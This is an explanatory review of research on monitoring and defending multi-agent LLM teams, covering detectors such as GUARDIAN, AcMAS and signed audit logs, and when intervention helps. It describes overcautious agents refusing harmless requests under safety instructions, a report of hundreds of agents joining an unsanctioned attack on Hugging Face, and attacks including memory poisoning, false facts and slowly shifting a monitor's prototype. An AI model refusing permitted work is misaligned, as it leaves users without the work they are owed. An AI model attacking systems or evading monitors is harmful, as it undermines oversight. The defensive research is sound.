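- *Vaccines*, which are false memories of having dealt with a malicious request in an unrelated situation. In the passive version, the agent remembered refusing. In the active version, it also remembered warning the others.

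Each combination of model and defence was tested in 36 simulations, three for each of 12 malicious requests. Robustness is the share of simulations that did not end in an explosion.

To measure cooperation, they took 30 agents from normal runs, each with a history of seven messages, and added one of the defences. They sent each agent six unusual but harmless requests. Cooperation is the share of these requests that the agents followed, as judged by GPT-4o. The table gives the published averages, in per cent.

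| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instructions | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

Safety instructions prevented some explosions but made agents refuse many harmless requests. In an extreme case, active instructions raised the robustness of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from 80.6% to 100% but reduced its cooperation from 91.7% to 16.7%. GPT-3.5's robustness fell from 86.1% to 72.2% with passive instructions and to 66.7% with active ones.

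Vaccines don't reduce cooperation on average, so making agents more secure doesn't always make them less helpful. An example of how to respond may teach an agent to recognize a malicious request, while a general warning may make it suspicious of anything unusual. The active vaccine's 13-point gain in robustness is well outside the margin of error, but the passive vaccine's 7-point gain could be due to chance.

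The cooperation test examines one agent's reply to one odd request, not whether a team finishes its work. But real work includes such requests. In the booking team, the customer's note that the director can double-book is legitimate but strange, and a programmer with strict safety instructions might ignore it. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and the attacks were simple, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current teams.

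### Following influence between agents

Another family of detectors represents the conversation as a graph, in which points stand for agents and arrows for messages. In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou, Wang and Yang show why it helps to include time. In their example, three agents write a biography of a computer scientist, and an attacker makes one of them give 2015 instead of 2016 as the year he left a post. In the next round, all three agents write 2015. A detector that compared only the answers from that round would find that the agents agree, but a graph that includes the earlier round still contains the path back to the agent that introduced the date.

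GUARDIAN works in five steps:

1. Create a point for every agent in every round, and draw an arrow from each agent to those that read its message in the next round.
2. Convert each agent's response into an embedding.
3. Combine each point's embedding with those of its neighbours, using a neural network designed for graphs. A further network combines information from different rounds.
4. Try to reconstruct the original embeddings and arrows from the result. Ordinary exchanges should be easier to reconstruct than unusual ones.
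5. Score each agent by how badly the reconstruction fits, and remove the agent with the highest score from later rounds.

The method needs no labelled attacks or access to the models' internals, and it looks for spreading hallucinations as well as attacks. But it flags unusual messages, which aren't always wrong. If only the booking team's reviewer notices a serious bug, its message may differ more from the others than a false statement that all the agents accept. Small changes can also be hard to detect from embeddings. Two sentences that differ only in "2015" and "2016" may have very similar embeddings.

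G-Safeguard and BlindGuard also use graphs. As Xu and colleagues describe them, G-Safeguard learns from graphs in which the malicious agents are labelled. BlindGuard learns without these labels, using contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar cases similar representations and different cases different ones. Both methods isolate the suspected agent, which stops it from sending more messages. But as Yang, Xu and colleagues point out, this doesn't repair what other agents have already stored or decided. For example, removing the agent that wrote 2015 would leave the wrong date in the other two biographies.

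Graph methods have particular trouble with teams that do not work in rounds. In many real teams, an agent acts whenever its next task is ready, so one agent may write five messages while another writes none, and some replies are based on old information. A detector trained on regular rounds then receives graphs unlike those in its training data.

### Comparing activations with normal runs

Xu and colleagues built AcMAS so that detection would not depend on the wording of messages or the order in which agents act. It compares the model's last-layer activation at the last token of an agent's response with activations from runs known to be free of attacks.

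To find out what is normal, AcMAS rescales each activation from the attack-free runs to length 1 and averages them. The result is the normal prototype μ. The distance of a new response from it is

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ).

If h and μ point in the same direction, δ is 0. AcMAS raises an alarm when δ is greater than 0.12, an angle of about 28 degrees. Xu and colleagues chose this threshold on validation data that included compromised agents, so the method needs some examples of attacks even though building the prototype does not. The best threshold varied only between 0.10 and 0.14 across their five tests.

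After an alarm, the agent writes its response again while AcMAS moves its activations towards the prototype:

h′ = h + λ · (μ − h), where λ = (δ − 0.12) ÷ (0.35 − 0.12), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

For an agent at a distance of 0.20, λ is 0.35, so the correction moves its activation about a third of the way to μ. At distances of 0.35 or more, λ is 1 and μ replaces the activation. The correction resembles the steering that keeps agents in role.

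The published formula is hard to reconcile with the results. The prototype is an average over many tasks, so replacing an activation with it should also erase information about the agent's current task. The formula also computes μ from activations of length 1 but leaves h at its original length, which is usually much greater. A partial correction would then mainly shorten h and hardly change its direction. The software may handle this differently from the formula.

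Correcting an activation by moving it towards normal adds no facts, so in the Tolkien example the agent can only give the right birthplace if the model already knows it or can find it elsewhere. Similarly, if an attacker changed the customer's notes in the booking team, steering would not restore the original notes.

### How AcMAS compared with graph methods

Xu and colleagues tested the detectors on five sets of tasks, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. AcMAS reached an average F1 of 0.94 when agents acted in rounds and 0.93 when they did not. They report 0.72 and 0.38 for the graph methods, but these two figures are not comparable with each other. The 0.72 belongs to G-Safeguard alone, while the 0.38 is an average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. These are the averages calculated from the detailed results:

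| Detector | F1, agents act in rounds | F1, no rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Without rounds, the graph methods were nearly useless. In the test with manipulated tool results, G-Safeguard did no better than chance, flagging 49% of the compromised agents and 50% of the sound ones.

When agents communicate in rounds, the graph methods may be better than their F1 scores suggest. In more than 90% of pairs of one compromised and one sound agent, G-Safeguard scored the compromised agent higher, so a different alarm threshold might have narrowed the gap.

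AcMAS may also have had an easier task than it would in practice. In the published example of memory poisoning, only the compromised agents' system prompt told them to answer from supplied material and convince the others. Their activations could differ from those of sound agents because of that prompt, whether or not the material was false. Giving sound agents the same prompt with correct material would test this.

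The effect of updating the prototype is also difficult to explain. When agents act in rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each round using the agents it did not flag. Without these updates, F1 in one test fell from 0.95 to 0.87. But AcMAS scored 0.93 on the same kind of task for teams without rounds, where it never updates the prototype.

The false-positive rate was between 4% and 7%. These errors add up over many responses, as they do when logs are judged step by step. If errors were independent, a 5% rate would give a team with no compromised agents a 64% chance of at least one false positive in 20 responses.

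Xu and colleagues then measured how the teams did with each defence. With AcMAS, teams completed 0.97 of their tasks, against 0.83 with G-Safeguard, which isolates suspects. But "completed" only means that the team produced an answer, right or wrong. The shares of correct answers, in per cent, are more informative:

| Condition | Common-sense questions | School mathematics | Questions that combine several facts |
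|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.1 |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 78.9 | 63.9 | 35.5 |
| Attack, BlindGuard | 73.5 | 58.1 | 33.2 |
| Attack, AcMAS | 98.6 | 81.3 | 61.9 |

With AcMAS, the teams were nearly as accurate as without an attack. Either better detection or the gentler response could explain its lead over the graph methods. Another test shows the effect of the response alone, at least on completion. When Xu and colleagues kept AcMAS's detector but isolated the flagged agents, completion on the questions that combine several facts fell from 0.98 to 0.68. Five specialised agents worked on each of these questions, and the others needed the one that was isolated.

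Detection adds about 0.2% to the model's response time, and each correction adds about 12%. The main practical limit is that AcMAS, like any probe on activations, can't be used with most closed models. Each type of model also needs its own prototype.

### Agents with different owners

The detectors described so far rely on somebody being able to see the whole team, which may not be possible when the agents belong to different organisations. If the booking team's reviewer belonged to one company and its tester to another, each company might record only its own agent's work, and a dishonest company could alter its record.

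Laws and colleagues studied teams of this kind, in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to an agent it chooses, and nobody sees the full plan. They found that teams running on gpt-6.1-sol failed every time the task reached a single malicious agent that directly returned a false answer. Other attacks increased the number of input tokens up to 7.7 times or extracted 94% of the relevant records in another agent's memory.

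Their defence is a record that no agent can secretly change. Each agent signs its message with a private digital key and includes a hash of the previous message, which is a short code calculated from the text. In practice, any change to the text produces a different code. If the tester altered the reviewer's message, the reviewer's signature would no longer match. If it removed the message, the hash in the next message would not match the message now before it. The user also signs the original task, a deadline and a list of permitted agents, so others can see if an agent changes them. The extra computation takes negligible time compared with running the models.

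A valid signature proves who wrote a message, but the message can still be false. An auditor therefore checks the signatures and hashes first, then gives the record to a language model along with the tailored prompt described above.

Across 13 kinds of attack, the auditing system blamed the malicious agent in 98% of cases. Its precision was lower, at 83%, because a broken link in the record does not show whether the sender or the receiver is lying. In those cases the system blames both, for a precision of 50%. The language model was least accurate with agents that passed on a false intermediate result, naming the right one in 83% of runs.

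These figures measure how well the auditor identifies the attacker, not how well it detects that an attack is happening. The auditor is told that exactly one agent is malicious and must name one even if none looks suspicious. A random guess among four agents would be right 25% of the time. On a run without an attacker, the auditor would accuse an innocent agent. Laws and colleagues report no tests on such runs.

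The auditor is meant for users who already suspect something, for example because the answer is wrong. But honest teams also give wrong answers. Teams running on a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved only 38% of the tasks when no agent was malicious. A user who used the auditor after each wrong answer would mostly be investigating honest mistakes. The method also assumes that malicious agents do not work together.

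### What counts as normal

All these detectors need a standard of normal behaviour. AcMAS gets it from runs that the developer knows are free of attacks. About 50 such runs were enough in Xu and colleagues' tests, but they had to come from the same kind of task.

When the researchers built the prototype from common-sense questions and then tested it on tasks involving tools, AcMAS flagged every sound agent. Adding 100 attack-free runs of the new kind to the 100 old ones made no difference. Adding 200 cut the false-positive rate to 16%, and adding 300 cut it to 7%. Rebuilding the prototype from new runs alone is quicker and takes 50 to 100 runs. A large distance from the prototype can therefore mean that the agent is compromised or that its task is unfamiliar. If the booking team moved from writing code to planning a launch, AcMAS could flag every agent.

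An attacker could also try to shift AcMAS's prototype gradually. AcMAS updates the prototype with the agents it has not flagged, so a compromised agent that stays just under the threshold could pull the prototype towards itself. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of attack to future work.

Other methods use the team's own behaviour as the standard and assume that most agents are sound. Yang, Xu and colleagues list an honest majority, reliable identities and complete logs among the conditions that defences may depend on. Some team structures can tolerate a bad member, but they also assume a limit on how many there are. AcMAS kept an F1 score above 0.90 with up to half of the agents compromised, but performed worse beyond that.

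Most of the agents in a team can go rogue even without an outside attacker. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that treated the majority's behaviour as normal could therefore have flagged the agents that did not take part.

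## Deciding whether and how to intervene

An alarm is useful only if the response to it does more good than harm. A response may rescue a failing run, but it may also spoil one that would have succeeded, because monitors raise false alarms and agents often correct their own mistakes. A developer therefore has to test the monitor and the response together.

### Six possible responses

Suppose the booking team's programmer put a false rule in the shared plan and has just followed it by writing code that rejects back-to-back meetings. The customer's notes, which the programmer has, allow such meetings. A monitor raises an alarm. The table lists six responses, roughly in order of how much they disrupt the run.

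| Response | What it can repair | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Show the agent the evidence it ignored | A decision that conflicts with something the agent has received | All earlier messages, until an agent corrects them |
| Regenerate one message | A slip the model would not usually repeat | The messages that led to the slip |
| Undo the last round | Whatever the agents wrote or changed in that round | Older errors |
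| Restart the run | Errors anywhere in the conversation | Faults in the prompts, tools and permissions |
| Isolate the agent | Further damage by that agent | False claims that others have accepted, and the agent's unfinished work |
| Replace the agent | A corrupted memory, or a model unsuited to the role | False claims that others have accepted, and any prompt that misled the first agent |

Showing the programmer the customer's notes could lead it to correct both the plan and the code. If it only regenerates its last message, it will read the false rule again and probably write the same code. AcMAS corrects an agent's activations while it rewrites its message, but this would also leave the false rule in the plan. Undoing a round helps only if the rule entered the plan in that round.

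A restart would remove the false rule but also all the team's correct work. Isolating the programmer would leave nobody to fix the code. A replacement programmer could fix the code but would need a summary of the work so far, and a summary that included the false rule would pass the error on.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the tester tries the program on the company's real calendar, which emails invitations to 30 people. No response can unsend them. If the tester sees evidence of its mistake, it can cancel the meeting and explain. Regenerating its message, undoing the round or restarting the run may delete the agents' record of the booking but not the emails, so the tester might send them again. Isolating or replacing the tester stops it from booking more rooms, but nobody will cancel the first booking unless another agent knows about it. The developer should keep a record of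 outside actions that survives every reset and give it to whichever agent continues the work.

It is better to check such an action before it happens. The monitor in *StepSafe* (2026) judges each proposed action before the software carries it out. The monitor also has to learn when not to step in. In one example, an agent handles personal data for a report it is authorised to write, and raising an alarm as soon as the data appeared would block legitimate work.

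The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) stops a run only after the tool calls that triggered the alarm have finished. This can save the tokens a hopeless run would have gone on to use, which is the benefit the paper measures. But the monitor would stop the booking team's tester only after the invitations had gone out.

Most failing runs probably leave time to respond, since only 11% of the customer-service failures that Naagarajan and Streif replayed had passed a point of no return.

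### Waiting for the agent to recover

Doing nothing is often reasonable, because agents correct many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors made by single agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 (52%) without outside help. In one run, an agent searching for flights typed the departure city into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake a step later and soon reopened the airline's site to continue the search.

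Recovery was usually quick, taking a median of two steps in the main set of tasks and three in a smaller set of web tasks. The recovery rate depended on the model and the task. In the main set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%. In the web tasks, a GPT-5 agent recovered from only 33%.

The researchers also trained a system called ReCoF to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Its input is the task and up to five recent steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified 64% of the errors that the agent would not fix, and when it predicted that the agent would not recover, it was right 72% of the time. The researchers had already located the errors used in this test, whereas a live monitor would have to detect them first. Duan and colleagues did not intervene, so their results don't show that acting on these predictions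 improves the work.

A developer could combine waiting with checks on risky actions. For example, the booking team's monitor could give the programmer two or three steps to correct faulty code but require a check before the tester sends any invitations.

### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple rule for when intervention pays. Run the same tasks with and without it, and measure three rates:

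- The failure rate p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention.
- The recovery rate r is the share of those failing tasks that succeed with intervention.
- The disruption rate d is the share of tasks that succeed without intervention but fail with it, out of all those that succeed without it.

Intervention rescues a share pr of all the tasks and spoils a share (1 − p)d. The change in the success rate is

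gain = pr − (1 − p)d.

The gain is positive when pr > d − pd, or p(r + d) > d. Intervention therefore pays only if

p > d ÷ (r + d).

Suppose intervention rescues 30% of the tasks the team would otherwise fail (r = 0.3) and spoils 10% of the tasks it would otherwise complete (d = 0.1). Intervention then raises the success rate only if the team would fail more than 25% of its tasks without it (0.1 ÷ 0.4). If the team would fail 40 tasks out of 100, intervention rescues 12 of them on average and spoils 6 of the other 60, so success rises by 6 points. If the team would fail only 15, intervention rescues 4.5 on average and spoils 8.5, so success falls by 4 points. The same monitor and response hurt the better team because it has fewer failures to rescue and more successes that can be spoiled.

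Both r and d depend on the response to an alarm as well as the monitor's accuracy. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 75% of failing runs and 12.5% of successful ones. If the response rescues 40% of the failing runs it interrupts, r is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If it spoils 80% of the successful runs it interrupts, d is 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. With the same monitor, a gentler response that spoiled only 20% of those successful runs would reduce d to 0.025 and the break-even failure rate to about 8%.

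The rule adds nothing when all three rates were measured on the same tasks, because the success rates already show whether intervention helped. The rule is useful for estimating what would happen if the failure rate changed, but r and d may change too. For instance, harder tasks may be both more likely to fail and harder to rescue.

### When an accurate monitor lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues tested the rule on single agents, not teams. The agents ran on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 or MiniMax-M2.1 in the smolagents framework. They worked on 30 GAIA tasks, 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, and 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts. The researchers generally ran each condition three times.

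They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the monitor, using 7,636 steps from HotPotQA and GAIA runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. On unseen tasks from those two sets, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a failing example a higher risk score than a successful one in 94% of pairs. A monitor with 14 billion parameters did no better.

When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the software responded in one of two ways. A *rollback* undid the agent's last action and let it try again. An *append* left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The researchers tried each response with the monitor's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted for overconfidence, giving four variants. An agent could take at most 15 actions, and the software could intervene at most three times.

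The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without intervention and with the best and worst of the four variants.

| Tasks and model | No intervention | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA, GLM | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
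| ALFWorld, Qwen | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld, GLM | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

No variant improved on the unmonitored agents in HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 26 points. Most of the damage occurred when the software interrupted an agent that already had the right answer. For example, one agent immediately gave 1974 as the year a variety show began, but after three interventions it searched at length and answered 2004. Interruptions could also use up the agent's remaining steps. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

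The researchers recommend not intervening in an agent's first two steps. On HotPotQA, intervening only after step 5 reduced the harm to Qwen's performance. But in ALFWorld, late intervention removed Qwen's gain, so the best timing depends on the task.

More detailed feedback did not reliably help either. When the warning included an explanation written for that case, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the unmonitored agent's rate. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

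On HotPotQA, using the monitor to time rollbacks worked hardly better than timing them at random. Qwen solved 51% of the questions with monitored rollbacks and 49% with equally frequent random ones, a difference well within the noise. Monitored resets did clearly better than random ones in the asymmetric detective game, but many teams in that game were stuck, while many of the HotPotQA agents had answered correctly straight away.

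#### How well the rule predicted the results

The researchers used a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks to predict the result of the full test with Qwen. In the pilot, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a break-even failure rate of 82%. The actual failure rate was higher, at 89%, so the rule predicted a gain. In the full test, the best variant improved Qwen's result by 2.8 points.

This is weak support. The pilot's percentages correspond to 16 rescued and 9 spoiled runs out of 150. If intervention made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 23% of such pilots. The gain in the full test had a p-value of 0.014 before correcting for the four variants. Multiplying it by four to correct for them gives 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

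The published counts of rescued and spoiled runs are also hard to reconcile with the success rates. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, the paper lists 66 rescued and 31 spoiled runs for Qwen. More rescued than spoiled runs would mean a higher success rate, but Qwen's fell on both sets. GLM's counts, 58 and 13, conflict with its results in the same way. For MiniMax, the text gives 7.3 disruptions per recovery, but the counts, 62 and 61, imply about one. I would rely on the success rates, which the paper also lists for each repetition, and would not use the paper's values of r and d for another system.

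#### Choosing between finished runs

Even a perfect monitor, one that triggered rollbacks only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better answer would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. Choosing between finished runs doesn't interrupt them, so it can't make a correct run fail.

The gain of 7 to 11 points is a ceiling, because reaching it requires always choosing the better answer. The researchers tried their monitor as the selector on HotPotQA questions where one run succeeded and the other failed. It chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, well short of that ceiling. These samples are too small to rule out a useful selector.

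### Repairing failed runs

The interventions in that study gave the agent little or no information about what was wrong. Other systems try to locate the error first. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tests one such system on runs still in progress. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repaired failed runs over several attempts, and *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repaired them by editing messages between agents in a team.

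| System | Agents | Failures rescued | Rescued by plain retries | Successful runs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real-Time Detection and Repair* | Single | 45% | 16% | 0 of 63 |
| AgentTether | Single | 69%, in up to three attempts | 43%, in up to three attempts | Not tested |
| DoVer, web tasks | Team | 18% to 28% of re-runs | Not tested | Not tested |
| DoVer, mathematics | Team | 49% of re-runs | Not tested | Not tested |

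The percentages are not comparable across rows, because the tasks, the models and the number of attempts all differ.

#### Naming the check that failed

The first system uses fixed checks. For example, it recalculates the total that an agent reports, using only the results that the agent's tools returned. It also checks that the agent made every required tool call. If a check fails, the system returns the agent to its last fact-gathering step and lets it continue with a hint.

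The best hint only named the failed check. It rescued 45% of 55 wrong runs, compared with 16% for a re-run without a hint. Hints that also gave the recalculated values rescued 36%, even though nearly half of them contained the correct total. Of the five kinds of hint the paper compares with plain re-runs, only the one that only named the check had a clear advantage after correction for multiple comparisons.

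Over all 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%. The checks never flagged a correct run, so none was lost. With a disruption rate of zero, the break-even failure rate is also zero, so intervention would improve the success rate however rarely the agent failed. But there were 63 correct runs, so the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 5%.

These were simple tasks on which software could recalculate the answer. The booking team could similarly check the number of tests the tester reports against the log, but it couldn't calculate whether the plan matched what the customer wanted. Some faults also return after a rollback. In a smaller experiment with deliberately inserted faults, retrying fixed four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal. It didn't fix runs with broken tools, because each retry fetched the same broken result.

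#### Keeping advice in force

Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a bank. After a failed run, AgentTether looks for unusual steps and traces how later steps depended on them. Another model then writes advice for the next attempt. If the agent drifts from the advice during that attempt, AgentTether can add reminders.

Agents need reminders because they tend to stop following advice over time. When they received it only at the start, half had gone against it by their 13th tool call. Advice alone turned 74 of 123 failed tasks into successes, and adding reminders raised that to 85.

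Reminders also did some harm. Among the banking tasks, adding reminders rescued 13 that advice alone had not, but lost 3 that advice alone had rescued. The 3 lost tasks received 29 interventions on average, compared with 11 for the 13 rescued. Repeated warnings around a necessary action seem to have made the agent revise its plan when it should have acted.

AgentTether used the benchmark's results to identify which runs had failed, and it stopped after the first success. Outside a benchmark, a developer often doesn't know that a run has failed. A system that also tried to repair correct runs might spoil some of them, and this experiment does not measure that risk.

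#### Editing a team's messages

DoVer is the only one of these systems that its developers tested on teams. They used Magentic-One, the team with an orchestrator and a web surfer, and another team that solves mathematics problems. DoVer works in four steps:

1. Divide the log of a failed run into sections, each beginning where the team made a new plan.
2. Have a model name a suspected error in each section.
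3. Write a correction, either to the plan or to the orchestrator's instruction to another agent.
4. Restore the team's saved state at that step, insert the correction and let the team continue. Repeat this three times.

Testing a correction also helps check whether the diagnosis behind it was right. In one run, DoVer attributed the failure to the web surfer agent not finding a file, and instructed the agent to open it. The agent had already opened the file, so the instruction changed nothing. The run failed again, and the developers could reject the diagnosis.

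Many tests were inconclusive because the team couldn't carry out the correction. This happened in 58% of the 99 sections from the GAIA tasks in Who&When. In one, DoVer told the web surfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After the developers added a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer rescued three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

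Correcting the suspected step worked better than reviewing the finished run. On the same set, 17.6% of DoVer's re-runs succeeded, while two methods that critiqued the final answer fixed none of 26 failed tasks. Ma and colleagues didn't compare DoVer with restoring the same state and continuing without a correction, so some of its successes may have come simply from trying again. DoVer also needs software that can save and restore the whole team's state, which took considerable engineering even in the two frameworks they used.

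#### A live test at Meta

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested corrective reminders on single coding agents used by engineers at Meta. A separate model checked each agent's log every few steps for loops, departures from instructions and repeated tool errors. If it found one, the software inserted a reminder into the agent's conversation. The system ran on half of the traffic for 15 days.

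The researchers report that agents recovered in 91% of runs with one reminder and 79% of runs with several. A run counted as recovered if a model judged that the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress, even if the resulting code was wrong. Some agents would have recovered without a reminder, and the researchers noticed that some had already recovered by the time a reminder arrived.

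Comparing the two halves of the traffic is more informative and shows much smaller effects. Engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. All three differences were statistically significant. The test didn't measure whether the finished work was right, so it doesn't provide the values of r and d required by the break-even rule.

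### Testing an intervention before using it

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention. With two controls added, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the monitor, its threshold, the response and the maximum number of interventions before the test.
2. Choose tasks like those the team will face, none of which helped to build the monitor. Prepare a way to check the final result that neither the agents nor the monitor can see.
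3. Run every task without intervention and with it, from the same starting state.
4. Run the tasks again with randomly timed interventions. Match their number and how far into the run they occur, so that the comparison isolates the monitor's judgement.
5. Spend the same amount of computation on repeated runs without intervention, counting the monitor's own use. Select one result per task without using the hidden check.
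6. Compare the shares of correct final results, and count the rescued and spoiled tasks.

For the booking team, the hidden check could be a set of tests based on the customer's notes, including one for back-to-back meetings. Fewer alarms, or agents overstepping their roles less often, would not count as success.

If intervening when a monitor raises an alert works better than not intervening, but no better than intervening at random times, the intervention may be useful but the monitor adds little. If running the team several times and selecting among the results works just as well, the developer may not need to intervene at all.

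Running each task only once per condition makes r and d misleading, because language models are partly random. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of success on every task, and the intervention does nothing. On average, 60% of the tasks that fail without the intervention will succeed with it, and 40% of those that succeed without it will fail with it. The developer would measure r as about 0.6 and d as about 0.4, although the intervention rescued and disrupted nothing. The net gain would be zero on average. To see how much of r and d is due to chance, the developer can run the tasks twice without intervention.

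#### How much noise to expect

For a success rate s measured on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s) ÷ n). At 60% success on 180 tasks, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 180), or about 3.7 points. The difference between two such conditions run on separate sets of 180 tasks has a standard error of about 5.2 points. Its 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 10 points either way, and a real gain of 6 points could appear as a loss in the measured results.

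Using the same tasks in both conditions helps, because only tasks with different outcomes affect the comparison. In the earlier example with 40% failures, intervention rescued 12% of all tasks and spoiled 6%. The standard error of the gain is then

√((0.12 + 0.06 − 0.06²) ÷ n),

or about 3.1 points with 180 tasks and 4.2 with 100. A 100-task pilot would therefore give an interval of roughly 8 points either side of the 6-point gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 385 tasks.

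A pilot of 50 to 100 tasks is still large enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's. Estimates of d are especially imprecise when the team usually fails. If only 5 of 50 tasks succeed without intervention, one spoiled task changes d by 20 percentage points.

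## Where designs built on roles reach their limits

Some teams keep failing in the same way even after a developer restarts them or gives the apparently faulty role to a stronger model. The cause is then probably how the developer divided the work.

Suppose the booking team keeps delivering programs that don't let the director double-book. Only the programmer has the customer's notes. The others work from its summary, which has a format with no place for exceptions. The reviewer and the tester can do their jobs perfectly and still miss the problem, and a monitor that watched each agent for misbehaviour would probably miss it too.

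### Vague and conflicting roles

A role description can make it impossible for an agent to behave correctly. Suppose a reviewer must send correct code to the tester by round 3 and must never edit code. If the programmer's code is still wrong in round 3, the reviewer has to break one of these rules. A monitor would flag the reviewer, although the fault is in its prompt.

Roles can also conflict. If the programmer's prompt puts the customer's notes first and the reviewer's prompt forbids all overlapping bookings, the two agents may send the director's exception back and forth until the run ends. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, name weak delegation and ambiguous instructions as recurring causes of failure in the runs behind the MAST taxonomy.

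A faulty agent may do more damage when it gives instructions than when it carries them out. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty in existing teams. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of 164 programming problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. Camel, a team of two, solved 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when its assistant was. The researchers suggest that an assistant whose role is to follow instructions struggles to recognise bad ones. With so few problems, either difference could be due to chance.

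### One model in several roles

A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the programmer. Suppose three agents each answer 20% of questions wrongly and the team takes a majority vote. If their mistakes are independent and the wrong agents always agree, the team is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the team is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent.

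Many teams run every role on the same model, so their agents are likely to share blind spots. Huang and colleagues found that a comment falsely claiming a bug had been fixed could lead all six systems they studied to accept faulty code.

Planting an additional error sometimes improved a team's work. In one run, one Camel agent had written a Fibonacci function with a mistake in it, and the researchers inserted a second. The other agent noticed only the inserted mistake and asked for a correction, but the first agent fixed both. In a system where agents debate, planted errors could also break up repetitive discussions, and they raised performance by up to 12.1% in one task.

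The evidence so far on using different models as a remedy is discouraging. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried 13 mixed teams on questions that require searching many web pages. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams without one scored 2.0 points higher, mostly thanks to their stronger member. These experiments often combined strong models with weak ones, so they don't show what happens when equally good models make different mistakes.

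### Information lost at handovers

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that prepares software for deployment. One agent specifies a verified software image, and another, working from different information, specifies a different one. A third agent combines their messages into a complete and valid configuration file that leaves out the verified image. The file would pass a test that only checks whether it is valid.

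The benchmark has 900 tasks from software engineering, operations and data engineering, each with planted material that tests for one of four risks. The table shows the best and worst results among four fairly small models.

| Risk | What the researchers planted | What they measured | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent abandons a rule | A firm rule for one agent, followed by messages inviting it to break the rule | Turns that broke the rule | 0.9% (Qwen-3.5-35B) | 10.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
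| A false belief spreads | A false fact given to one agent | Later responses that relied on it | 17.7% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 40.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Private information leaks | Private identifiers in an earlier task | Identifiers that reappeared in the next task | 2.6% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 4.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Information is lost | An identifier that should reach the last agent | How far it travelled, as a share of the full distance | 94.0% (Qwen-3.5-35B) | 62.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

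No model was best at everything, and the differences in leakage were too small to be statistically reliable.

How far the identifier travelled depended on how the agents were connected. With GPT-4.1 mini, it covered 96% to 100% of the distance in teams where messages could go directly to the agents that needed them, 78% in branching teams, and 50% in teams where several branches merged. Across the four models, the pattern of connections explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in how far the identifier travelled.

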